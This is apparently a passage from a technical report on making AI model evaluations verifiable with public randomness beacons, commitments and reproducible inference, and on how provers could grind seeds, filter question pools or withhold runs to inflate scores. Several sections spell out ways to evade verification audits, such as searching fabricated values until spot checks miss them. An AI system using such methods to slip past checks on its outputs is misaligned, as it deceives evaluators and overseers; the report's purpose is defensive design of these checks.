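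**Key rotation.** Song's design lets a provider change its sampling key or hidden prompts without making a new commitment to the weights. The current software has to repeat a setup proof after each change, which takes about an hour for Qwen3-0.6B on a consumer GPU. This hardly discourages grinding, because a developer can try a thousand keys and make the setup proof only for the best one. The new configuration commitment also hides whether the key, the prompts or both have changed, so an evaluator should treat every such commitment as a new key registration and obtain a new b afterwards. Changing a VRF key doesn't affect the model's commitment, but the change is public, so a registry can refuse a replacement until the evaluation is over.

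## Public randomness beacons

A public randomness beacon publishes a new random value at announced times, for anyone to use. Nobody should be able to predict or influence the value, and anyone should be able to verify it afterwards. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) also requires each round to have only one valid value, so that no party can produce a second one later.

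Predicting a beacon's value is as harmful as influencing it, because a prover that learns the value in advance can choose its VRF key or its model to suit it.

### drand

The League of Entropy runs a beacon called drand. drand's *Join us as a partner!* describes the League as a coalition of 15 independent organisations. In each round their servers jointly sign a message containing the round number, and the hash of the signature is the random value.

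The servers use BLS signatures (the letters stand for Boneh, Lynn and Shacham). As in the elliptic-curve VRF, the secret key is a number x, and the signature on a message m is the curve point

σ = x · H(m)

The public key is X = x · g, where g is a fixed point. To check a signature, the verifier uses a pairing, a function e of two points in which a multiplier on either point becomes an exponent on the result:

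e(H(m), X) = e(σ, g)

Both sides equal e(H(m), g)^x, and no other σ passes. The signers therefore can't produce several valid signatures and publish the one they like.

Anyone who knew x could compute every future value, so no server holds it. drand's *Cryptography* explains how the servers jointly create shares of x, so that any t of them can sign and a smaller group learns nothing about x. With three servers and a threshold of two, the shares lie on a line whose height at zero is x. If the line is q(i) = 5 + 3i, then x is 5 and the servers hold 8, 11 and 14. Servers 1 and 2 could recover x as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, and servers 1 and 3 could recover it as (3 × 8 − 14)/2 = 5. To sign, servers 1 and 2 apply the same weights to their partial signatures, which gives 2 × 8H(m) − 11H(m) = 5H(m) without computing x. Every pair gets the same signature, so nobody gains by choosing which servers respond.

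The threshold t must be at least f + 1 to prevent f dishonest servers out of n from signing by themselves, and at most n − f to prevent them from blocking a signature (*DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System*, 2018). If they could block a round, any fallback would give them another draw. With 15 servers, a threshold of eight would prevent seven dishonest ones from signing alone or blocking a signature.

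drand (2020) announced a relaunch of its main network with nine servers and a threshold of five. The same notice mentions two servers belonging to one company, Protocol Labs. An evaluator should therefore check the current threshold and count organisations rather than servers. If enough servers to reach the threshold colluded, they still couldn't change a value, but they could compute future ones and pass them to a prover without leaving a trace.

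drand's *Getting Started* lists three main networks, each with its own identifying hash. A protocol has to name one of them, or the prover could choose among three values for the same moment. The network called quicknet, which drand (2023) launched in August 2023, produces a value every three seconds. It signs only the round number, while the older default network also includes the previous signature. If quicknet stopped for an hour, its missing rounds would still have the same values once the servers signed them, as long as they kept the same key. The rule for an outage can therefore be to wait for the named round.

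### The NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the sole operator of its beacon. Every 60 seconds it publishes a pulse containing 512 random bits, a timestamp, a signature and a hash of the previous pulse. NIST still labels version 2.0 "Beta" and "work in progress". NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists the reference document as a draft, although NIST had planned a final version for 2022.

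Because of the hashes, NIST can't change an old pulse without contradicting later ones that users have saved. But the hashes don't prevent NIST, or an intruder in its systems, from knowing pulses before they are published. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromised beacon that encrypts a counter instead of using fresh random bits. Its local random values look random to anyone without the key, but its final outputs are no longer guaranteed to be unpredictable.

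A compromised beacon could also steer its output. If its hardware can make about a million signatures a minute, it can prepare a million versions of a pulse and publish the one it prefers. Kelsey and colleagues estimate that generating a day's pulses in advance would allow about a thousand times as many versions. A colluding prover would run out of money before the beacon ran out of versions, because the prover has to run the model for each one. In the earlier example of a 200-question benchmark, a million runs would cost about $1.4 million.

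Users can combine beacons to depend less on any one operator. In the procedure Kelsey and colleagues propose, each pulse contains a hash of a value that the beacon will reveal in its next pulse. The user hashes the outputs of two beacons together with the values they reveal, and the result is random if either beacon is honest. A dishonest beacon can withhold its value, and if the rules then allow another attempt, it gets an extra draw.

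Hashing a NIST pulse with a drand value from five minutes later would be simpler. A dishonest operator at NIST would have to publish the pulse before knowing the drand value, and dishonest drand servers couldn't predict an honest pulse. Somebody would need to record that the pulse appeared on time, since an operator who published it late could choose it after seeing the drand value.

### RANDAO and withheld contributions

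In a joint coin toss, the last participant to open a commitment can see the result and quit. Beacons that collect contributions from many participants have the same weakness. RANDAO, the beacon built into the Ethereum blockchain, is the best-studied case.

Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 12-second slots and selects a validator to propose a block in each slot. A validator's chance of selection depends on its stake. Each proposer signs the epoch number, and the protocol XORs the hash of that signature into the running RANDAO value. Only one signature is valid, so the proposer can't choose its contribution but can withhold it by not publishing a block.

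Suppose the running value is R, and one staking pool controls the last two slots, with contributions a and b. By publishing or withholding each block, the pool can make the final value R, R ⊕ a, R ⊕ b or R ⊕ a ⊕ b. A pool that controls the last k slots can choose among 2^k values, so K = 2^k in the gain formula. The table gives the results for the 200-question example and a pool with 20% of the stake, assuming that the pool hasn't manipulated earlier epochs.

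| Last slots controlled (k) | Values to choose from (K) | Expected gain in score (points) | How often a 20% pool controls at least k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | Every 32 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | Every 2.7 hours |
| 4 | 16 | 3.9 | Every 2.8 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.3 | Every 119 years |

If the evaluation names an epoch before anyone knows who will control its end, such a pool can expect to add only about 0.3 points, because it usually has no choice. Ethereum selects the proposers for an epoch from the RANDAO value two epochs earlier, so the named epoch should be more than two epochs ahead.

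Researchers have mostly calculated how many extra slots a pool could win. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) found that the best withholding strategy gives a pool with 5% of the stake 5.048% of the slots, a pool with 10% of the stake 10.19%, and a pool with 20% of the stake 20.68%. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues) showed that a large pool can also push other validators' blocks off the chain, which may double its gain in extra slots. The paper found no statistically significant traces of such attacks in Ethereum's records.

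These small gains and the absence of detected attacks give evaluators only weak reassurance. A pool that wants more slots loses income with each block it withholds, but a developer might gladly accept that loss for a better seed. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) found that the incentive to manipulate depends heavily on what the pool can earn. It rises, for instance, if consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate blocks.

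A developer wouldn't need its own stake to influence the result. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a contract through which whoever controls the last slots can auction the choice of which blocks to withhold. The seller reveals its contributions so buyers can compute every possible result, and the contract pays out after checking which blocks are missing.

Naming a distant epoch doesn't help much against a large enough coalition. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, colluders who control 33% of the validators could win a chosen future slot 99.5% of the time by manipulating one epoch after another until they reach it.

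*Unpredictable RANDAO* proposes having committees produce the contributions with threshold signatures, which would reduce the choice from 2^k values to k + 1. For k = 10, that would leave 11 values instead of 1,024 and lower the expected gain from 7.3 points to about 3.5. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) randomises the order in which participants reveal their values. Participants then can't arrange in advance to be last, but whoever comes last can still withhold their value.

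### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function (VDF) takes a long time to compute, even with many processors, but its result is quick to check. One common construction repeatedly squares a number in a group whose size nobody knows. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so the squarings can't be done in parallel.

A beacon can collect contributions until a deadline, combine them into a value s, and publish f(s), where f is a VDF that takes an hour to compute. Participants must then decide whether to withhold their contributions before anyone can know the result. They also can't suppress the result, because anyone can compute it from s. *Good things come to those who wait* (Bonneau, Bünz et al., 2024) proves that fair coin tossing without an honest majority requires some form of delay function. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ et al., 2026)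 aims to close the gap between this requirement and the stronger assumptions of existing protocols.

The main risk is an attacker with faster hardware. If honest users need time T and the attacker's hardware is δ times as fast, the attacker finishes in time T/δ. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, compare the cost of such an attack with its possible rewards and conclude that many proposed delays of a few seconds are too short. Their model counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker finishes before the honest users. But to bias an evaluation, the attacker has to finish before the deadline for contributions, which is much harder if the delay is long.

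An evaluator could apply a one-hour VDF to a RANDAO value without changing Ethereum. Someone who controls the last five slots has about a minute between the last honest block and their own final decision, so they would need hardware 60 times as fast as everyone else's to compute the VDF's output in time. An hour's delay is too long for selecting a blockchain's next proposers but acceptable for an evaluation, since proving one run of the 200-question example already takes nearly seven hours.

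### Committing before the round

A beacon value can give only one seed if everything else that affects the seed or the score is already fixed. An evaluation should therefore proceed in this order:

1. The prover commits to the weights and registers its VRF key, if it uses one.
2. Both sides write a statement M that covers these commitments, the questions (or a salted commitment to them), the number of samples, the decoding policy and the grading method. M also names a beacon network and a future round.
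3. Several independent services record the hash of M and sign receipts showing when they received it.
4. The named round produces a value ρ, and the seed is r = hash(label ‖ hash(M) ‖ ρ).
5. The prover runs the model and proves the replies for that seed.

Kelsey and colleagues advise writing down in advance what happens if the beacon fails. The NIST beacon can skip a pulse, so a protocol that uses it needs a fallback, but the fallback gives a dishonest beacon operator a reason to skip a pulse.

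NoCherry, a system built by Karamuk and colleagues, follows a similar order for a related problem. The owner of a private benchmark wants to show outsiders a sample of its questions, and the outsiders want to be sure the owner didn't pick the best ones. The owner commits to every question and sends the commitment to several servers. A quicknet value then determines which questions the owner reveals.

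The signed commitment names the current round a, and every server uses round a + 2. A server refuses the commitment if round a + 2 is less than a second away or has already passed. Without this rule, two servers that received the same commitment at slightly different times could assign it to different rounds and select different questions. In 630 trials with three servers, many with deliberate delays, all 807 accepted submissions used the right round.

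The short schedule leaves the owner only two to five seconds to reach every server. In one set of 140 trials, 14 failed to complete at all three servers. A model evaluation doesn't need such a short schedule, so the evaluator can name a round a day ahead, which is 28,800 rounds on quicknet.

### How the order can fail

A beacon gives almost no protection if the prover can choose a round that has already passed, even though anyone can check that the value is authentic. Quicknet produces a thousand values in 50 minutes, and a prover that runs the 200-question benchmark with each of them can add about 7.2 points to its score by reporting the best run.

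When no commitment was published in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend default times, preferably noon on the first day of a month. This leaves fewer values to choose from, but a developer that looks back over a year of monthly values still has 12, enough to add about 3.6 points.

A beacon value has a reliable timestamp, but Lim and Yong warn that this timestamp alone doesn't show when the prover became bound to its commitment. Suppose a developer publishes a document that says "we will use round 30,000,000". Anyone can look up when that round took place, but the developer may have written the document a week after the round. Copying a recent beacon value into the commitment doesn't solve this, because it proves only that the commitment is newer than that value, and the evaluation needs proof that it is older than the named round.

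The receipts can also be false. A server that colludes with the prover can wait for the beacon value, accept a commitment chosen to suit that value, and sign a receipt with an earlier time. Nobody can detect the false time from that receipt alone. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the verifier name a set of servers in advance and require a receipt from each, so backdating works only if all of them collude. If the verifier instead accepted receipts from any three servers, the prover could set up three of its own.

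Accurate receipts don't protect against a beacon operator who tells the prover a future value before the prover commits. Combining beacons from unrelated operators makes this collusion harder. Even if every operator is honest, a prover may still be able to register several candidates before the same round.

### Comparing the sources of a seed

| Source | Who must be trusted | Who can check the seed's origin later | Delay | Who knows the seed |
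|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's nonce | The verifier, to choose it at random and send only one | The verifier, and anyone who trusts it | One message | Prover and verifier |
| drand value | Enough drand servers to keep colluders below the threshold, and at least one server that signs receipts | Anyone | Until the named round, at least a few seconds | Everyone, once the round's value appears |
| NIST pulse | NIST, and at least one server that signs receipts | Anyone who trusts NIST | Until the named pulse, usually a minute or more | Everyone, once the pulse appears |
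| VRF applied to a nonce or beacon value | Whoever supplies that value, not to reveal it to the prover early | The same people as for the nonce or beacon value | The same as for the nonce or beacon value | The prover, until it releases the output |

A nonce is enough for a private audit, but a public score needs a beacon. Of the two beacons in the table, drand is the better default because it doesn't depend on a single operator and an outage doesn't force the evaluator to switch to another round.

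With a beacon alone, everyone learns the random numbers at the same time as the prover. This does no harm if the weights are public and the evaluation runs once. A provider with secret weights can keep the random numbers hidden by applying a PRF to the beacon value, using a key it committed to before the named round.

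## Choices that remain after the seed rule is fixed

A public rule for computing the seed from named inputs protects the verifier only if the prover can't change those inputs once it can compute the seed. Otherwise, controlling an input is as good as choosing the seed directly. If the rules let the prover choose b bits of the inputs, it has K = 2^b seeds to choose from.

If a prover chooses among whole runs, b free bits give it K = 2^b seeds, and the earlier bound on the gain, σ√(2 ln K), becomes σ√(2b ln 2), or about 1.18σ√b. Quadrupling the number of free bits therefore only doubles the bound. In the example of 200 questions, 80 of which the model gets right half the time, 20 free bits would give about a million seeds and raise the best score from 50% to about 61%, if the prover could pay for a million runs. Three free bits are far more useful if the prover can set them separately for each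 question, because it can then keep the best of eight replies to every question and score 69.8% for a few dollars.

The remaining choices include registering a VRF key after learning the questions and withholding blocks from RANDAO. Others are harder to notice because they belong to parts of the protocol that seem unrelated to randomness.

### Inputs that look harmless

A commitment that hides its contents includes a random blinding value, such as the salt in a commitment to confidential questions. The prover picks this value, and every new value gives a new commitment to the same data. If the seed is a hash of the commitment, the prover can get as many seeds as it likes without changing the model. Sable doesn't have this problem because Solberg commits to the weights with a plain Merkle root, a single hash at the top of a tree of hashes, which anyone can recompute from a public checkpoint.

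Protocols that need blinding can leave the blinded commitments out of the seed formula. If the seed depends only on a later beacon value and the name of the evaluation, two registrations that differ only in their blinding values produce identical replies. The commitments still have to come before the beacon value.

The choice of weights is harder to remove, because the replies depend on the weights even if the seed does not. By choosing whether to flip the last bit of each of 20 weights, a developer can produce about a million models that no user could tell apart. Converting the model to integers offers choices that are easier to defend. Lim and Yong set the scales of their integer TinyLlama model once with ordinary text and once with a random token sequence generated from the number 42. The two versions agreed with the original model on 84.8% and 84.9% of next tokens. A developer could justify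 either version, or one generated from 43 instead. Solberg's conversion program is deterministic, which removes this choice, but the developer still decides which training checkpoint to convert.

The prover can also vary the prompt. Adding a space or writing "Final answer:" in place of "Answer:" gives a new hash. If the seed covers a list of 200 questions in order, the list can be arranged in 200! ways, which gives the prover about 1,245 bits of freedom. Keeping the benchmark's published order removes this freedom.

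Session identifiers, request numbers and timestamps are worse, because they usually change with every request. A prover that chooses a 32-bit identifier can pick from about four billion seeds for each question. In Lim and Yong's protocol, the auditor assigns the identifier.

If an unpredictable value arrives after the prover has made all these choices, the prover cannot use them for grinding, provided it registered only one set. Suppose a developer registers a thousand statements for the same evaluation before the named beacon round, each with a different blinding value. When the beacon value appears, the developer computes a thousand seeds, runs the model with each and shows the evaluator the best run. The receipt for that run's statement is genuine and its timestamp is correct, but the developer has gained about 7.2 points. The services that record statements must therefore accept only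 one per evaluation, or publish the full list so that a verifier can see the other 999.

### The pool behind the questions

Some evaluations use a random value to select the questions as well as to sample the replies. The prover may then be able to tamper with the question pool.

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap in its own design. The system lets a bank prove facts about a lending model to a supervisor without showing the model or its customers' records. The main test used a published nonce to select 32,768 of 409,905 US mortgage application records from 2022, and proved the difference in approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants in 32 separate proofs. The nonce stops the bank from choosing which records are sampled. But the bank never commits to the full collection, so it could remove unfavorable records before the nonce is published, and the proof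 that it sampled correctly would still pass.

Filtering the question pool can raise a score more than grinding seeds. Suppose the 200-question example is a fair sample from a large pool in which the model answers 30% of the questions correctly every time, 30% incorrectly every time, and the other 40% correctly half the time. If the prover quietly removes the questions the model always gets wrong, the expected score rises from 50% to 71% with only one seed. Without filtering, the prover could reach only 70%, even with unlimited seeds.

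Uddin and colleagues propose that the bank commit to the whole collection on a fixed schedule, before anyone issues a nonce for that period. The bank would do this alongside filings the law already requires, which it can't easily change afterwards. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent is for someone other than the developer to write the pool and publish a commitment to it. Uddin and colleagues haven't implemented their fix, and their experiments used a fixed string instead of a fresh nonce.

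A supervisor who takes the nonce from a public beacon can still choose when to take it. A supervisor who favours a bank could watch the beacon and act on a day when the value selects records that suit the bank. In the 200-question example, waiting for the best of 30 daily values would add about 4.6 points. Publishing the dates in advance removes this choice.

### "Verifiably random" elliptic curves

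A public derivation rule has already failed this way in cryptography. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a few standard curves, and whoever proposes a curve might know of a secret weakness in it. Several standards therefore included a seed with each curve, with one of the curve's coefficients computed from a hash of that seed. Some of these standards described the curves as "verifiably random".

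*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) showed that confirming that a curve follows from its seed does not reveal how many seeds were tried before it. In place of a secret weakness, the researchers looked for a harmless mark, a coefficient that begins with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, which occurs by chance in one of every 2^32 curves. They hashed one seed after another on 41 graphics cards, each of which could compute 170 million hashes a second. Within seven hours they had a 256-bit curve that carried the mark and passed all the usual security tests. The researchers, who call themselves the BADA55 Research Team, searched about 2^50 curves in roughly two days and published three.

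One response is to take the seed from something nobody could have invented, such as the digits of π or e. A German consortium called Brainpool did this for its curves. Bernstein and colleagues replied by varying the hash function, the seed length, the way of moving from one seed to the next, and the mathematical constant. Each choice had few options, but together they gave about 2^20 natural-sounding procedures. This time they looked for BADA55 anywhere in a coefficient, which has a 1 in 2^17 chance of appearing, and several procedures produced it.

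The BADA55 Research Team published a curve that started from cos(1). According to the team's *New VPR curves* (2015), Johannes Merkle objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice compared with π and e. The team then published a second curve that started from e and carried the same mark. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, took the main lesson to be how much freedom a few innocent-looking choices leave.

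An evaluation has at least as many such choices. A developer who takes the seed from the digits of π might choose among four temperatures, four maximum lengths, eight prompt templates, four hash functions and two question orders. Picking the best of these 1,024 combinations is enough to add about 7.3 points by luck alone, and some of the settings will also raise the model's average score. Each choice would look reasonable in a methods section. A seed taken from a famous constant therefore protects less against grinding than one taken from a value that appears after the choices are final.

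A published procedure also offers no protection unless someone runs it. Bernstein and colleagues discovered that the procedure in the Brainpool standard doesn't produce any of the standard's curves below 512 bits. They found no mention of this in Brainpool's documents, although the standard was about ten years old.

### Grinding the choice of what to audit

Lim and Yong's search on GPT-2, mentioned earlier, works like seed grinding, except that the hash selects which chunks of the computation to prove and doesn't affect the tokens. The attacker keeps changing a fabricated value until none of the selected chunks contains it.

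GPT-2 has 27 chunks in their system, and the hash selects from the 25 that are not at the ends. The fabricated value lies between two chunks and makes both of them false. If q is the probability that a random selection misses both false chunks, the attacker should need 1/q attempts on average. Lim and Yong ran 200 trials for each of four selection sizes:

| Chunks selected | Chance of catching one attempt | Expected attempts (1/q) | Average in 200 trials | Most attempts in any trial | Average time |
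|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 | 14 ms |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 | 17 ms |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 | 21 ms |
| 10 | 65.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 | 38 ms |

The last column multiplies the average number of attempts by the measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. On average, the attacker needs less than a twentieth of a second to evade an audit that should catch it 65% of the time. Selecting more chunks hardly helps. Even if the hash selected 23 of the 25, it would miss both false chunks about once in 300 attempts, and 300 attempts take under four seconds. The audit would have to select at least 24 chunks to guarantee that it includes a false one.

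Seed grinding follows the same 1/q rule, where q is the probability of a score that satisfies the prover. But each attempt is a run of the 200-question benchmark, which by the earlier estimate takes 32 minutes on a GPU, about 150,000 times as long as one of Lim and Yong's attempts. Someone attacking an audit challenge can therefore make, for almost nothing, a number of attempts that would cost a model developer real money.

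As a control, Lim and Yong also kept the fake commitment fixed and selected chunks using 2,000 different outside values. With ten chunks selected, the fake went undetected 33.9% of the time, close to the theoretical 35% for an attacker who can't try again.

This is why Lim and Yong want an outside service to record only one manifest (the full list of commitments for a computation) per request before the challenge appears. The limit has to apply to the request itself, because a prover who could open a new session for the same request, or register several manifests and pick one later, could search as before. Their software can check a proof against an expected outside value, but they haven't built the recording service.

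### Steering a hash of everyone's commitments

A group could try to do without an outside value by hashing together something from each member. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, describe a network in which several computers rerun parts of a model and compare their intermediate results. Each computer posts a Merkle root r_i of its results. The network then computes

R = Hash(r_1, r_2, …, r_n)

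and uses R to decide which numbers each computer must reveal for checking. Wang and colleagues state a lemma that nobody can predict these positions at the time of committing, provided that the network computes R only after all the roots are in.

The lemma fails for the last computer to post. That computer can already see the other n − 1 roots, and the hash function is public, so it can compute R for any root it might post. It also has many roots to choose from, because the network tolerates small numerical differences between machines. The computer can change the last digits of one harmless number and get a new root that still passes.

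Suppose a fraction α of a computer's numbers are false and the check covers n of the numbers. A single attempt then passes with probability (1 − α)^n. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing n large enough to keep this probability below a small limit δ. A computer that searches for a passing selection needs about 1/δ attempts, or about 10,000 if the limit is 1 in 10,000. Each attempt takes a few hashes, so the search would finish in well under a second. Searching wouldn't help a computer that had skipped the work entirely, because almost all its numbers would be wrong and every selection would include some of them.

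Elsewhere in the same paper, the positions come from a VRF applied to the posted roots using the network scheduler's key. The last computer can't evaluate this function, so it can't search alone. The scheduler can, and Wang and colleagues include a dishonest scheduler among the possible attackers. If it cooperates with the last computer, the two can search together. Adding a beacon value released after the posting deadline would stop them both.

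A joint coin toss doesn't have this weakness, because nobody reveals a contribution until everyone has committed to one.

### Refusals and retries

A prover that refuses a request gets another draw if the verifier responds with a fresh nonce. Solberg points out that when Sable samples at a positive temperature, a server could refuse requests until it receives a nonce that gives a favorable output. In the 200-question example, a server that refused each of the 80 uncertain questions until a nonce gave the right answer would score 70%, after about 80 refusals in total.

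Solberg suggests that clients either count refusals for each prompt, which would make those 80 refusals stand out, or send a nonce only after the server has committed to answering. The server could still fail to reply, but a client who holds the commitment can prove that the server broke it.

Even an honest server sometimes has to stop without replying. Sable's integer arithmetic has fixed ranges, and if a number inside the model leaves its range, no valid reply exists. Because Sable is for public weights, a client can confirm the failure by running the model. With secret weights, the client would have to trust the server, unless the server could prove the failure.

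Network errors and crashes are harmless if the verifier sends the same nonce again. In Sable, the same nonce, prompt and policy produce the same reply, so the server gains nothing from a second attempt. An evaluator can therefore allow many retries as long as it never replaces the nonce. Lim and Yong likewise recommend tying each retry to the original request and recording missed deadlines.

### Why a missing answer must count against the prover

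Cryptography alone can't stop a party from gaining an advantage by quitting. Suppose two parties toss a coin by Blum's method, and the first to learn the result wants heads. If that party quits whenever the result is tails, and the other party then tosses a coin alone, heads comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%.

More rounds can shrink this advantage but not remove it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any two-party coin toss with r rounds, if an honest party must always end up with a result, one of the parties can shift the odds by an amount on the order of 1/r. Each party needs a fallback result at every point in case the other quits. The two fallback results are unrelated before the first message, so they agree half the time, but they must always agree after the last. At least one message must therefore raise the rate of agreement by an amount on the order of 1/r, and a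 party can exploit that by quitting at the right moment. A delay function avoids the limit because the remaining party can finish the computation alone.

An evaluator can count a missing answer as the outcome the prover least wants, so that withholding an answer never improves the score. This is simpler than replacing the missing result with a fair one, which an evaluator doesn't have to do.

Leaving missing answers out of the total lets a developer raise a model's score by withholding wrong answers. A model that gets 100 of 200 questions right would score 100% if its developer withheld the other 100 answers. With a limit of ten missing answers, the developer could still raise the score from 50% to 52.6% (100 out of 190).

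Which outcome is unfavourable depends on the test:

- On an ordinary benchmark, the developer wants a high score, so a missing answer counts as wrong.
- In a test of harmful replies, a missing reply counts as harmful. A developer whose model gave five harmful replies to 500 prompts could otherwise withhold them and report none.
- In a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer usually wants the model to fail, so a missing attempt counts as a success at the dangerous task.

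The last two rules can penalize an honest developer. If a test allows harmful replies to at most 1% of prompts, and a faulty connection loses 2% of the replies, even a perfectly safe model fails. Retries with the same nonce should recover most of the lost replies. For the rest, the evaluator can publish a range. With three harmful replies and four missing ones, the true number of harmful replies is between three and seven. A range is also useful when different readers will use the result for different purposes, since it isn't always clear whether the developer would prefer a higher or lower number.

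### Restarting trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and signs a statement about which program it ran. Uddin and colleagues consider it a serious alternative to cryptographic proofs. Programs run in it at nearly full speed, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken such hardware before, as in the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's version.

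The owner of such hardware can still grind seeds. The hardware can draw a random seed internally, run the model and sign the result without letting the owner see or choose the seed. But the owner can read the score and, if it is disappointing, restart the program to get a new seed. After 16 runs, the owner has 16 correctly signed results and can show the best one, for an expected gain of 3.9 points in the example.

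A counter that survives restarts can reveal repeated runs. The program has to increase the counter before it draws the seed, and include the new value in the signed result. If it increased the counter only at the end, the owner could cut the power just before that step and the run would not be counted. A verifier who receives result number 16 knows to ask about the other 15. Each processor has its own counter, so the verifier must also name the processor in advance. Otherwise the owner could run the program once on each of 16 machines and present only the best result, which would be numbered 1.

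A simpler option is to compute the seed from the verifier's nonce rather than let the hardware draw it, so that a restart produces the same replies. Alternatively, the program could encrypt its results so that only the evaluator can read them. The owner could still restart it, but wouldn't know which runs were worth keeping, provided that running times and the lengths of the encrypted replies didn't reveal the scores.

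### Runs that nobody publishes

Every protection so far applies within a single evaluation. A developer can still complete ten evaluations, each with a fresh nonce and no cheating, and publish only the best. In the example, this adds about 3.4 points. The proof for the published run is correct and its seed is random, so no check of that run could reveal the other nine.

A public registry would make every started run visible. The developer would have to enter each run before anyone could know its seed, and include the model commitment, the benchmark and a deadline for the result. Uddin and colleagues propose a registry for bank supervision that would publish each nonce before the period it governs. Such registries don't yet exist in bank supervision, and a list of nonces wouldn't be enough here because the registry would also have to show which runs never produced a result.

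A complete list makes extra runs useful. The average of all ten runs in the example has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 2.24 for a single run. If nine of the ten results are missing, a reader can see that and discount the tenth. A registry could also declare in advance that only the first run counts, which brings K back to 1.

A developer could try to get around the list by entering one model under several names. If the commitments hide the weights, ten entries for the same model look like ten different models, and the developer could release only the entry with the best score. The registry should therefore show how many runs each organisation has started, whatever it calls its models.

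A registry can't prevent private practice runs. These don't compromise the official seed, which nobody knows yet, but the developer can use them to estimate its score. A developer could try twenty benchmarks in private and register only for the five on which its model does best. The registry would then hold five honest results and no record of the other fifteen. To prevent this, someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or a large customer, has to decide which tests a model must take.

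## Re-running, statistical tests and the room left by rounding

A seed rule fixes a single reply only if the same seed always produces the same tokens. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the tokens may differ between runs, so a verifier who re-runs the model has to accept small differences. The prover can then choose among the acceptable replies, even if it could not influence the seed.

### Why the same seed can give different tokens

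Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, and the hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is too small to change the first sum. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

A GPU computes each logit by adding up thousands of products in several pieces. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows GPU code in which the number of pieces depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The last digits of a user's logits can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this changing load as the main reason services answer the same request differently. Willison quotes the company's remark that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

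A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are almost tied. But once it changes which token is chosen, the model continues from different text and the replies diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies. The runs used greedy decoding, which draws no random numbers, so a fixed seed couldn't have helped. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) accordingly treats seeding the random numbers and reproducing the arithmetic as separate problems.

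Batch-invariant kernels solve the arithmetic problem on a given machine. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists normalization, matrix multiplication and attention as the main operations that need replacing. The kernels aren't enough, because the serving software also splits prompts into chunks and reuses stored results. *Vosti* (2026) therefore defines determinism for the whole serving system.

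This reproducibility can greatly slow inference. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one deterministic request to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the special kernels by padding batches to a constant shape, because most ordinary kernels give the same result for a token wherever it is in a batch of that shape.

If the model, software and GPU type are fixed, the verifier can repeat the run and require identical tokens. A different GPU or software version may add numbers in a different order, so the parties must agree on the setup before the seed appears. If the provider could choose among four setups afterwards, it might get four different replies to each question. In the earlier 200-question example, that could raise the expected score from 50% to 67.5%.

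### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR for verifiers who have the weights but can't reproduce the provider's setup exactly. The verifier feeds the prompt and the claimed reply through its own copy of the model in one pass, which typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. It also recomputes the Gumbel noise from the shared seed. At each position it compares the claimed token t* with the token t̂ that its own calculation selects:

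δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T · g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T · g[t*])

Here ℓ stands for the logits, g for the noise and T for the temperature. The score δ is zero if the provider's and verifier's tokens agree and small if they were nearly tied. In the earlier three-token example with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the noise selected the second token. A provider that claimed the first would score 0.41 at that position, and one that claimed the third would score 0.92. The verifier caps very large scores and averages over many tokens. Because it always continues from the provider's text, one rounding difference doesn't spoil the comparison of later tokens.

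Karvonen and colleagues tested three models at a temperature of 1, with up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, or at most about a million tokens per configuration. They report that over 98% of tokens usually match, but the rate varies with the model and the setup:

| Provider's setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right seed, vLLM software on two GPU types | 99% | 99% | 97–100% |
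| Right seed, Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Right seed, weights rounded to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

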